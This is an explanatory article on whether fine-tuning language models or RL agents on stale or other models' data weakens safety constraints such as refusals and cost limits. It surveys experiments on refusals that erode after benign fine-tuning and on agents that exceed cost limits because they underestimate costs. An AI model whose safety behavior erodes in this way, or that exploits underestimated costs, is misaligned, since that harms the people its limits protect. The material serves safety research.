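# Does training on old data or other models' outputs weaken safety constraints?

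## What counts as stale or borrowed data, and how erosion is measured

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse requests for help with serious harm. A behavioral constraint is a limit that the model should keep whatever its task, such as refusing those requests or staying under a spending cap when it works as a purchasing agent. Further training can unintentionally weaken a constraint, even when the new data is unrelated to it. One suspected cause is where the data comes from. A model can train on responses it generates during training, or on responses produced earlier by an older version of itself, a different model or a person. The question is whether the second kind of data makes a model less likely to keep its constraints.

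A developer might try to improve the mathematics of a chat model that refuses harmful requests by training it on correct solutions written by another model. The solutions contain nothing dangerous. After training, the developer tests the model on the same harmful requests again. If it now answers requests that it used to refuse, the training has weakened its safety constraints, and the developer will want to know whether this happened because another model wrote the solutions.

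Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran an experiment close to this one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on correct answers by the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Accuracy on the puzzle rose by 25.5 percentage points, but average accuracy on five other tests, two of them tests of safety behavior, fell by 36.4 points. When the same small model learned from its own attempts by reinforcement learning, it gained 60.4 points on the puzzle, and its average on the other tests did not fall. The two runs differ in who wrote the answers, when they wrote them and how the training used them, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the gap. The 36.4-point drop is also an average over quite different abilities, so it does not measure refusals.

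### Policies and the data they produce

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the language model as the policy. The situation, or state, is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Sampling from the model until the response ends produces a rollout. For an agent that acts in an environment, a rollout is the whole sequence of actions.

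The policy that produced a piece of training data is its behavior policy. Training is on-policy when the behavior policy is the current version of the model in training, and off-policy otherwise. Each update changes the model, so a response that was on-policy when the developer collected it goes stale as training continues, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. They reserve "offline" for learning from a fixed collection. Yang and colleagues use "on-policy" more loosely, applying it to PPO and GRPO, two popular reinforcement learning algorithms, although both can take several update steps on one batch of rollouts and the steps after the first are strictly off-policy.

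It helps to order the sources from most distant to nearest. Chen and colleagues tried a version of each.

| Who produced the data | Term | Version in Chen and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Another model, or people | Borrowed | Answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| A fixed snapshot of the same model | Stale, and more so with every update | Answers by the model as it was before training |
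| The same model some updates ago | Stale, but recent | Answers redrawn at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts) |
| The current model | On-policy | Answers drawn at every step of reinforcement learning |

On the second rung, training a model on answers from a fixed snapshot of itself still caused severe losses on other tasks. Redrawing the answers each epoch reduced the losses to mild or none in tests on two Qwen models. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that isolates the snapshot case further. Researchers sampled responses from Qwen3-32B and trained the same model on them without filtering. The data matched the model's own distribution exactly at the first step, but every practical learning rate made the model worse at following instructions. The researchers tentatively suggest that any finite batch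 differs a little from the distribution behind it, so the first update moves the model slightly, and the rest of the dataset then comes from an earlier version of the model.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policy lag, the age of the data in model updates, from policy drift, the difference in behavior between the policy that generated the data and the one being trained. Four large updates can cause more drift than forty small ones. Drift can occur even at zero lag, because the software that generates text quickly and the software that trains the model may give the same token slightly different probabilities. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on stable off-policy training, therefore counts a different inference engine as a separate behavior policy.

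### Four ways of using the data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of given responses, token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ the model $\pi$ maximizes

$$\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The formula has no term for who wrote $y$. An answer from a person, a rival's model or last week's checkpoint gets the same treatment.

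In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces rollouts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded rollouts more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The score may come from a program that checks a sum, a person's judgment or another model. The rollouts normally come from the current version of the model, but training can also use older rollouts or another model's.

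Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest kind is SFT on text that the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to produce it. The teacher can be an old copy of the student without making the data stale, because the current student still generates the text.

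A replay buffer stores past experience so that training can draw on it repeatedly. Replay buffers are common where experience is hard to collect, as with robots, because each recorded step can be used for many updates. According to Yang and colleagues, they are still uncommon in RL for language models, where a fresh rollout takes only computing time.

### Covariate shift

The classic argument for training a learner on its own data comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies a demonstrator from recordings. Ordinary machine learning theory assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that one mistake can lead to more when a learner's own actions determine its later test cases. One of their problems was a racing game, where recordings of a good driver contain mostly good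 positions on the track. One clumsy turn puts the learner at the edge, where it has few or no examples, so a second mistake becomes more likely. This difference between training situations and those met in use is called covariate shift.

Suppose that the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the demonstrator's situations, that the task lasts $T$ steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Write $J(\pi)$ for the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ for the demonstrator's. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

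$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each, and in the worst case it spoils every step after it, up to $T$ of them.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost is at most $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. But the total cost of a hundred steps cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative at this length. In a more realistic bad case, where one mistake ruins every later step, the expected number of bad steps is about 37. Ross and colleagues also cite Kääriäinen's sequence-prediction example, whose formula gives about 29. That formula fits a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which an error carries forward until a second error cancels it. A hundred unrelated predictions with the same error rate would contain one mistake on average.

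Now let $\epsilon$ be the error rate in the situations that the learner reaches. The extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator recovers at once and $u$ is 1, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1. If recovery is impossible, as after driving off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is then no better than the earlier one.

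In DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, the learner acts, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner is retrained on these labels together with the data from all earlier rounds. This produces low error on the situations the learner itself encounters. Every label is borrowed from the demonstrator, and most of the situations in the dataset are stale because they come from older versions of the learner. The method works because the dataset covers the situations where the learner goes wrong, which is a much weaker requirement than strict on-policy training.

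For a language model, the steps are tokens or lines of reasoning, and the demonstrator's situations are the beginnings of responses that a teacher wrote. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) restates the quadratic worst case for students that learn reasoning from a teacher's text and must then continue from their own. However, *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners often find plain imitation effective. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the quadratic growth is avoidable without new data from the learner, provided the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and is trained with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. If the total reward also has a fixed range, the error need not grow with the length of the task, and it did not in the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game.

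The first of those conditions often fails in practice because a small student cannot represent everything a large teacher does. For that case, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can again grow with response length. This result applies to every objective that adds up a loss per token, including those in online imitation methods such as DAgger. So in theory, the danger of borrowed data depends on how well the student can match the teacher, how long the responses are, and whether the student can recover from a bad start.

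None of this fully explains the arithmetic example either. The prompt is part of the situation, and no Countdown puzzle resembles a request for help with a weapon. Neither reinforcement learning on the model's own solutions nor SFT on borrowed ones includes such requests. Both leave the same gap between training and test, yet Chen and colleagues measured very different side effects, so something other than compounding errors must account for the difference.

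### Correcting for the wrong responses

A mismatch can exist even where the situations are identical. Give an old and a new version of a model the same prompt, and the old one may favor a reply that the new one rarely gives. Training on the old replies then over-represents that choice. The standard repair is importance sampling: multiply each sample's contribution by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)},$$

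the probability that the current policy $\pi$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, divided by the probability that the behavior policy $\mu$ gave it. A reply that the old version chose 20% of the time and the new one would choose 10% of the time counts half. On average over many samples, the weighted data behaves as if the current policy had produced it.

For a whole response the weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, and products of many factors run away. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 500 tokens, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. At 0.99 per token it is about 0.0066. A change of one percent in either direction thus separates two responses by a factor of more than 20,000, and a few lucky rollouts dominate the batch. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the variance of the weight under the simplifying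 assumption that the ratios are independent:

$$\prod_{t}(1+\chi_t^2) - 1,$$

where $\chi_t^2$ measures how far the two policies disagree at token $t$. With a disagreement of 0.01 at every token, 500 tokens again bring the variance to roughly 144, and it grows exponentially with length.

Most algorithms therefore use a less exact correction. GRPO weights each token by its own ratio alone, which is stable but wrong on average, because the ratio ignores how the response reached that point. GSPO takes the geometric mean over the response, which gives a stable 1.01 in the example above but is also biased. Zhang and colleagues prefer the product of the ratios up to the current token, which is unbiased and varies less than the full product, though it still becomes more erratic toward the end of a long response. Hu and colleagues note that the per-token version corrects the choice of action at each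 stored history, but the histories themselves still come from the old policy, so it fixes the mismatch in responses but not the covariate shift. The remaining error is at most proportional to the square of the drift summed over the response, similar to the $T^2$ in imitation learning.

Importance sampling also has limits that apply to any choice of ratio. It requires the behavior policy's probability for each token, which doesn't exist for text a person wrote. Standard SFT makes no such correction. Importance sampling corrects only the estimate of the training objective. If the reward depends only on correct sums, training will not reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, even with perfect importance weights.

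### Measuring a constraint

The basic test for refusals is a set of harmful prompts. The refusal rate is the share that the model declines to answer, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share that gets a response judged harmful. The two need not add up to 100%. A model that declines 90 prompts out of 100, gives harmful answers to 6 and produces useless text for the other 4 has a refusal rate of 90% and an ASR of 6%. This matters especially after fine-tuning, since a damaged model may stop refusing but also lose the ability to produce anything dangerous. Both rates also depend on the judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model.

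A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on both measures. Measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, would reveal this. If training lowers both over-refusal and the refusal rate on harmful prompts, the model may have become more willing to answer in general. If only the refusal rate on harmful prompts falls, the model has become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

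For an agent under a cost limit, each step $t$ has a cost $c_t$ (money, energy, contact with an obstacle), and the constraint is usually that the expected sum of $c_t$ over an episode stays below a limit $d$. Because the constraint applies to the average, an agent can satisfy it while often exceeding $d$ in individual episodes. For example, with a limit of 25, an agent whose episodes cost 0 half the time and 40 the other half averages 20 and satisfies the constraint.

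Erosion is a measured fall in a model's adherence to a constraint it kept before the training in question. Measuring it requires running the same test before and after that training. Thinking Machines did this for instruction following rather than refusals. Qwen3-8B scored 85% on a standard test and dropped to 45% after training on the company's internal documents. When chat data made up 30% of the training mix, the score fell only to 79%, and on-policy distillation with the original model as teacher then raised it to 83%.

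Many experiments can't measure erosion because the model had no safety constraint to begin with. Suppose a developer takes a model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 80% and trains it on borrowed refusals, which lowers the ASR to 30%, while fresh refusals would have lowered it to 10%. The borrowed data eroded nothing; it made the model safer, but by less than fresh data would have. Similarly, when a robot controller learns from scratch under a safety limit, early violations show that it has not yet learned the limit. Such results are relevant to how to train a safe model, but they are weak evidence that stale or borrowed data would damage one that is already safe.

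### What else could explain a fall

Data from different sources usually differs in other ways too, most obviously in content. Another model's answers may include harmful ones, or may simply be more obliging, and the same text would weaken refusals no matter who wrote it. Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers in both their borrowed and their snapshot data, which deals with errors in arithmetic. Removing plainly harmful text may not be enough, though. They cite earlier work by He and colleagues on identifying benign training examples that break a model's safety behavior.

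Differences in prompts are easier to overlook. A borrowed dataset usually comes with its own prompts, while a model's own data answers prompts the developer chose. Even when both datasets start from the same prompts, filtering can make them differ again. A small model solves mainly the easier puzzles, so keeping only correct answers can skew its dataset toward easy prompts more than a large model's. A fair comparison has to use the same prompts both before and after filtering.

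The training loss often changes along with the data, and this can matter a lot, as in cliff walking, a textbook problem that Yang and colleagues describe. The shortest route to the goal runs along a cliff edge, and an agent that explores will sometimes step off. Q-learning, an off-policy method, learns the route along the edge because its update assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step. SARSA, an on-policy method, learns a longer route inland because its update accounts for the agent's random exploratory moves. Both agents can gather fresh experience from the environment in the same way, so the difference in caution comes from the update rule and not from the age of the data.

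Comparisons of RL with SFT raise the same problem, which Chen and colleagues tested for. RL often includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model (a direction-dependent measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Removing the penalty left the trade-off between gains and losses about the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Losses also stayed low when they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison of answers to the same prompt. The best control is the SFT run with answers redrawn each epoch, because it makes the data fresher without changing the loss function.

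The last thing to check is the size of the update, because a model that changes little will forget little. Chen and colleagues found that a learning rate ten times smaller reduced the losses from SFT on the model's own stored answers, but the model then never reached the same target accuracy, even with more epochs. A small update may also partly explain their REINFORCE result. On Countdown, the Llama model gained only 7.5 points with REINFORCE, against 25.5 for SFT on borrowed answers, so its lack of losses on other tasks may partly reflect how little it learned. This explanation is less plausible for GRPO, which gained 60.4 points with no average loss. But a gain on the target task measures only indirectly how much the model has changed. It is more direct to compare the model's output probabilities before and after training, on the prompts where the constraint applies.

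## Replay buffers and fixed logs in reinforcement learning with a cost limit

Some constraints are numerical limits, such as a maximum number of collisions per trip for a delivery robot, so an experimenter can measure exactly how far a policy exceeds them. Researchers who work with such limits have a practical reason to use old data, because a robot or car can damage things while gathering new data. Most of their agents start untrained, so few of the violations below are cases where training weakened a constraint the agent already followed.

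With a reward $r_t$ as well as a cost $c_t$ at each step, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the limit and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards and costs count less. Discounting shrinks the numbers, so a limit for a whole episode needs converting. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, multiply it by $(1-\gamma^T)/(T(1-\gamma))$ for an episode of $T$ steps. With $T = 1000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 25 per episode becomes about 2.5. An error of 0.5 in the estimated cost then corresponds to about 5 units per episode, so small errors matter.

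### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to enforce the limit is to put a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and training alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times estimated cost. The other changes the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat{C} - d)\big),$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the estimated cumulative cost and $\alpha$ a step size. While the estimate exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and costly actions become less attractive. Once the estimate is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls again.

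These methods depend on the cost estimate $\hat{C}$. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that errors in estimated cost do more harm than errors in estimated reward. If every reward estimate is too high by 5, the best action still ranks first, but cost has to be compared with a fixed limit. If the true cost is 26, the limit is 25 and the estimate is 24, then $\lambda$ falls when it should rise, and the next policy will probably have a higher cost.

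Li and colleagues note that most methods for reinforcement learning with a cost limit are on-policy. One reason is that on-policy methods can estimate cost from episodes the current policy has just run.

### How replayed data lowers the cost estimate

An off-policy method keeps a replay buffer of single steps, each with its state, action, reward, cost and next state $s'$. From these it trains an estimator $Q_c(s,a)$, which predicts the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. The training target for a stored step is

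$$c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The target contains another estimate from the same network, which is known as bootstrapping. Replay is sound in principle because a stored step remains valid when the policy changes. A robot that hit a wall after turning left would hit it again if it made the same turn. The target also needs no importance sampling, because it takes $a'$ from the current policy.

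Older policies filled the buffer, and they may seldom have taken $a'$ in that state, so its cost estimate is an extrapolation with a larger error than usual. As long as $\lambda$ is above zero, training also pushes the policy toward actions with low estimated cost, including some whose estimates are low only because of negative errors. The policy therefore favors actions whose cost is underestimated, even if the errors average zero over all actions.

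Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 unless both are 12, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 9. With a limit of 9.5, the constraint looks satisfied on average, although both actions exceed the limit. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages about 8.004, because it is 12 only when all ten errors are positive.

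Bootstrapping then accumulates the shortfall, because an estimate that is too low at $s'$ lowers the target for the state before it, and so on back through earlier states. If every step adds a shortfall of 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total is $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$, which is 40% of the converted limit of 2.5. Real shortfalls vary from step to step, so this only illustrates the scale.

The two-action example uses no old data. Its bias comes from choosing the minimum of noisy estimates, and stale data makes the bias worse by increasing the noise. Errors of plus or minus 4, for example, would double the bias from 1 to 2. Stale data can also affect the multiplier update. In Wu and colleagues' published algorithm, this update averages estimated cost over a batch from the buffer, but the constraint applies to the states that the current policy reaches. This is another case of covariate shift, and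 it can make the average too high or too low.

### Making the estimate more cautious

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the bias with SAC-Lag, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with a replay buffer. They measured the true cost during training by running the current policy for 100 episodes and averaging the discounted total costs. SAC-Lag severely underestimated the cost on two example tasks, and its policies did poorly at staying within the limit.

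Their remedy is to train several cost networks on the same data from different starting weights, and to use an upper confidence bound in place of a single estimate:

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean} + k \cdot \text{standard deviation}.$$

If four networks estimate 7, 9, 10 and 10, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is about 1.22. With $k = 0.5$, the value used in most of their tasks, the bound is about 9.6. If the limit is 9.5, the multiplier now rises, as it should if the true cost is 10. The networks tend to disagree most where the buffer holds little data, so the extra margin applies mainly to unfamiliar actions. However, the policy also avoids some actions that the limit would allow.

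To recover some of that reward, the full method, called CAL, adds a penalty on the squared gap between the bound and the limit, which makes the policy and the multiplier oscillate less. A steadier policy keeps visiting the same region, so the buffer fills with data from there, the networks' estimates move closer together, and the margin shrinks. CAL therefore replays old data heavily but still depends on new data close to the current policy.

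The tests used simulated robots in Safety-Gym, where a robot presses buttons or pushes a box among obstacles, and in MuJoCo, where it earns reward for running, with a speed limit set at half the speed an unconstrained agent reached. CAL matched the best on-policy methods on reward and constraint satisfaction, but it used far fewer steps than their 5 million and had fewer violations during training. No on-policy method met the limit on every task.

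In an ablation, setting $k$ to zero removed only the safety margin and left the replay buffer in place. Violations became much more frequent, and on two tasks the policy never settled under the limit. So replay was compatible with the constraint once the estimate was cautious enough. The amount of reuse also supports this conclusion. CAL made 20 updates per step of experience in most tasks, and when Wu and colleagues raised the number of updates for competing off-policy methods, reward improved but constraint satisfaction did not.

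CAL was also tested on a real advertising platform, where an agent places bids for advertisers who each set a target return on their spending. A fixed policy placed all the bids for a week, producing 51.2 million records, before training could update it. In the fourth week, CAL missed the targets at a rate of 17.26%, against 19.50% to 23.07% for four other methods, and advertisers paid more than twice as much as under the next-best method. CUP, which was designed for on-policy training, came second on both measures. Being designed for replay was therefore evidently no advantage by itself, even when all the data came in week-long batches.

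### The same bias with fresh data

Some on-policy methods also underestimate cost, so stale data is not the whole cause. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, examined two on-policy methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits how far each update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier according to the size, history and trend of the violation. The researchers compared each method's cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both methods underestimated cost consistently and by a significant amount in several environments.

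The two-action example would predict this result, because a neural network has some error even on fresh data and minimization selects the negative errors. The result also weakens the case against replay, since a violation in off-policy training is no longer good evidence that old data caused it. Wu and colleagues measured the bias in an off-policy method and Gao and colleagues measured it in on-policy methods, but these were separate experiments, so they don't show how much old data adds to the bias.

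Gao and colleagues' proposed remedy, MICE, itself relies on stored data. It stores unsafe states that the previous policy visited. When the agent enters a similar state, MICE adds an extra cost, scaled by how wrong the earlier estimates were. A cap on the KL divergence between successive policies keeps the stored states relevant. MICE had no constraint violations throughout training on four simulated running tasks, and significantly fewer than the comparison methods on four navigation tasks.

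Adding a constant to every cost estimate did not work as well, because the correction needs to be larger where the danger is greater. In one ablation, raising the constant from 3 to 5 made violations more frequent and lowered reward.

### Violations during training and afterwards

On-policy training also carries a safety risk. The agent discards each batch of experience after brief use, so it needs more experience in total, and any accidents during training are real unless it trains in a simulator. An off-policy agent needs fewer steps but may take riskier ones. It often gathers data with an exploration policy that deliberately differs from the policy being trained, and a limit on the trained policy does not restrain the exploration policy.

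COX-Q, the method that Li and colleagues propose, changes both how the agent explores and how it estimates cost. During exploration, the agent shifts each action toward higher estimated reward, but only as far as the limit on estimated cost allows. In states where estimated cost is already too high, it looks for a direction that neither lowers estimated reward nor raises estimated cost. The largest permitted shift depends on costs in a recent part of the buffer, which is close to on-policy data. To estimate cost, COX-Q has each network predict a range of outcomes, then pools the predictions and can discard the lowest.

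On running tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q soon brought test costs close to zero and kept exploration costs near or below the limit. Navigation tasks were harder because most steps cost nothing, so the buffer held few examples of danger at first. COX-Q therefore underestimated cost and exceeded the limit early on, both while exploring and in tests, though the bias later converged to zero. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main obstacle in such tasks, more than exploration. The on-policy methods earned much less reward on these tasks but kept to the limit, which differs from what Wu and colleagues reported on their own tasks.

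The most useful comparison comes from simulated driving, because Li and colleagues counted accidents during and after training. They trained each method for 512,000 steps on each of three scenarios: overtaking on a highway, crossing traffic at an intersection without lights, and crossing traffic at a T-junction without lights. They then ran 2,000 test drives per scenario. The totals below cover collisions and driving off the road. The training column excludes the first 5,120 steps.

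| Method | Training data | Accidents in training | Accidents in 6,000 test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | On-policy | 14,179 | 918 |
| SAC-Lag | Replay | 5,290 | 288 |
| CAL | Replay | 3,958 | 253 |
| ORAC | Replay | 10,641 | 152 |
| COX-Q | Replay | 4,582 | 138 |

CPPO-PID, the on-policy method, did worst in both columns. All five methods trained for the same number of steps, and on-policy methods learn more slowly per step, so it might have become safer with more training, but that training would have added to its 14,179 accidents. SAC-Lag did well for a method with a known bias, probably in part because this version, as Li and colleagues describe it, has a more cautious cost estimator. Each method had only one training run, so the small differences mean little, though a threefold gap is less likely to be due to chance.

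Both columns are needed because ORAC had nearly the same number of accidents in tests as COX-Q but more than twice as many in training, where it explores optimistically with no limit on the cost of data collection. Some of ORAC's safety in tests also came from running out of time, which happened in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking drives.

Whether accidents in training or in testing matter more depends on where the training happens and how long the policy will be in use. COX-Q had 624 more accidents than CAL in training, but about 1.9 fewer per 100 test drives. If all the training accidents had happened on real roads, COX-Q's lower accident rate would have offset the extra 624 after about 33,000 drives. If the training took place in a simulator, only the final policy's accidents would count.

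### Learning from a fixed log

An agent can avoid accidents during training by learning only from a fixed log, such as a hospital's treatment records or a fleet's driving data, without taking any actions. But then it can't correct a bad cost estimate during training. An agent with a replay buffer will try an action whose cost it has underestimated, incur the true cost and store the result. With a fixed log, the mistake lasts until deployment. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how biased cost estimates move the multiplier in the wrong direction, which makes the policy unsafe or needlessly cautious.

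One defense is to keep the learned policy close to the behavior policy, so that it rarely needs an estimate for an unfamiliar action. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) shows that this fails when the log contains both safe and unsafe driving, because the policy will reproduce some of the unsafe driving. Deleting the unsafe episodes prevents this, but it also removes the most rewarding actions, many of which may be safe in themselves.

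Their alternative, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), treats unseen actions as unsafe. It has three steps:

1. A separate network learns what the actions in the log look like. When the policy proposes an action unlike them, training raises its estimated cost above the limit, up to 1.5 times the limit in practice. The estimates for familiar actions should stay roughly as they were.
2. The reward estimator gives no credit for future actions whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. It counts their future reward as zero.
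3. The policy maximizes estimated reward, again with zero for any action over the limit.

CPQ can therefore combine good actions from safe and unsafe episodes without copying the mixture. Xu and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots whose cost was the torque on their motors, with a limit of 30. Half of each log came from a policy trained to respect that limit, and half from one trained only for reward. CPQ met the limit on all three robots and earned more reward than two Lagrangian methods that also stayed close to the logged actions. An earlier method for constrained learning from logs failed to learn a good policy on any of them because its estimates for unseen actions were too inaccurate. CPQ was sometimes more conservative than necessary because its detector also flagged some actions similar to those in the log.

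CPQ did less well in later tests by Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. Their method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model to imitate the log, then trains a simpler policy, penalizing its KL divergence from the diffusion model. When raising reward and lowering cost require opposite changes to the policy, DRCORL removes the conflicting part of each change. Like CAL, it assesses safety using an upper confidence bound over several cost networks.

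The robots had a cost limit of 10. Each cell below shows cost as a multiple of that limit, where anything above 1 is a violation, followed by reward on a scale from 0 (the worst episode in the log) to 1 (the best). BCQ-Lag is one of the Lagrangian methods that Xu and colleagues had also tested.

| Robot | Imitating the log | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.36 / 0.99 | 8.40 / 0.99 | 0.00 / −1.01 | 0.89 / 0.88 |
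| HalfCheetah | 19.04 / 0.98 | 63.94 / 1.06 | 14.7 / 0.71 | 0.00 / 0.86 |
| Hopper | 12.14 / 0.76 | 14.92 / 0.81 | 0.00 / 0.57 | 0.79 / 0.68 |
| Walker2D | 5.38 / 0.78 | 0.07 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.74 |

Plain imitation exceeded the cost limit on every robot, by a factor of 4 to 19. DRCORL learned from the same borrowed data and always stayed under the limit, so the source of the data cannot explain the violations. The logs contain high-cost behavior, and imitation copies it regardless of the limit. CPQ treats unseen actions as unsafe, which helps only if its estimates for familiar actions are also right. It exceeded the limit almost fifteenfold on HalfCheetah. On Ant it stayed under the limit but earned less reward than the worst episode in the log.

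Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on the cost of the learned policy $\tilde\pi$:

$$V_c(\tilde\pi) \le V_c(\pi_b) + \frac{(c_{\max} + \gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $V_c$ is expected discounted cost, $\pi_b$ is the behavior policy, $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step, and $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ is a cap on the KL divergence, in both directions, between the learned policy and $\pi_b$. The remaining term, $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$, measures how much more the behavior policy's actions can cost than the learned policy's. The paper presents the bound as a guarantee that a policy close enough to the log is at least as safe as the log. But with $c_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, a divergence of 0.0001 and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}} = 0$, the added term is about 141. No policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound guarantees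 nothing at these values. Staying close to the log also doesn't keep a policy within the cost limit if the log exceeds it. The experiments are a better reason to trust the method than the bound is.

A perfectly safe log has a different weakness, because it contains no examples of what to avoid. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by giving the agent a description of the constraint along with the data. Records of violations from other sources can therefore be valuable for training a cost estimator, provided that each record includes its cost, a label that imitation does not use.

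### When the limit or the environment has changed

A log may be older than the rule the agent has to follow. If only the limit has changed, the recorded costs are still correct, and a developer can train a new policy on the same log with the new limit. Xu and colleagues varied the limit this way and found CPQ robust to the change. Guo and colleagues tested DRCORL with limits of 10, 20 and 30, and it stayed under all three. Copying only the safe episodes doesn't adapt like this, because the old limit determined which episodes counted as safe.

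Methods with a multiplier generally have to be retrained for each new limit, which is slow. According to *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), changing the limit during training can destabilize the multiplier, so developers have to fix the limit beforehand. Several methods therefore give the limit to the policy as an input, so that one trained policy can serve many limits. In *SaFormer* (2023), researchers tested this on three logs of a simulated running robot, setting four limits for each log at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the recorded episodes' costs. SaFormer met 11 of the 12 limits without retraining. It missed the strictest limit on the smallest log, which had 202 episodes, while the others each had more than 1,000. Only about 20 of the 202 episodes can have met that limit, and the researchers suspect that this was too few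 to learn from.

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains several policies with different balances of reward and cost and switches between them once the cost limit is known. This method was safe on a larger share of tasks than the methods it was compared with. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer* uses its cost estimator at deployment to reject actions that would exceed the current limit. This makes the limit easy to change, but the check depends on how accurate the cost estimates from the old log are.

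A changed environment is a more serious problem, because the recorded steps may now be wrong. A log from dry roads gives braking distances that are too short for ice. Reweighting the driver's choices cannot correct this, because the error is in their recorded outcomes. *DARA* (2022), which deals only with reward, argues that earlier methods for learning from logs overlook such changes and handle them poorly. *MESA* (2021) addresses such changes in tasks with a safety constraint. It assumes accident logs from several environments that respond differently to the agent's actions, plus a small log from the new one. The agent learns how to adapt quickly from the old logs, then uses the small log to adapt to the new environment. Some data from the new environment is therefore still necessary, although it need not come from the current policy.

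A developer can also train an agent on a log and then let it continue learning in the real environment. This is the closest that research on cost limits comes to testing erosion, since the policy may already keep its limit when the new training begins. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) found that the multiplier does not carry over from the log to live training. On a task in which a ball has to circle inside a safe region, training on the log produced a multiplier of about 1,500, while live training needed only about 0.65. Starting with too high a value can stall learning by keeping the agent from exploring rewarding actions. If the value is too low, the penalty cannot hold down the cost, and the agent may violate the limit extensively before the multiplier rises enough.

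## Old rollouts in the asynchronous training of language models

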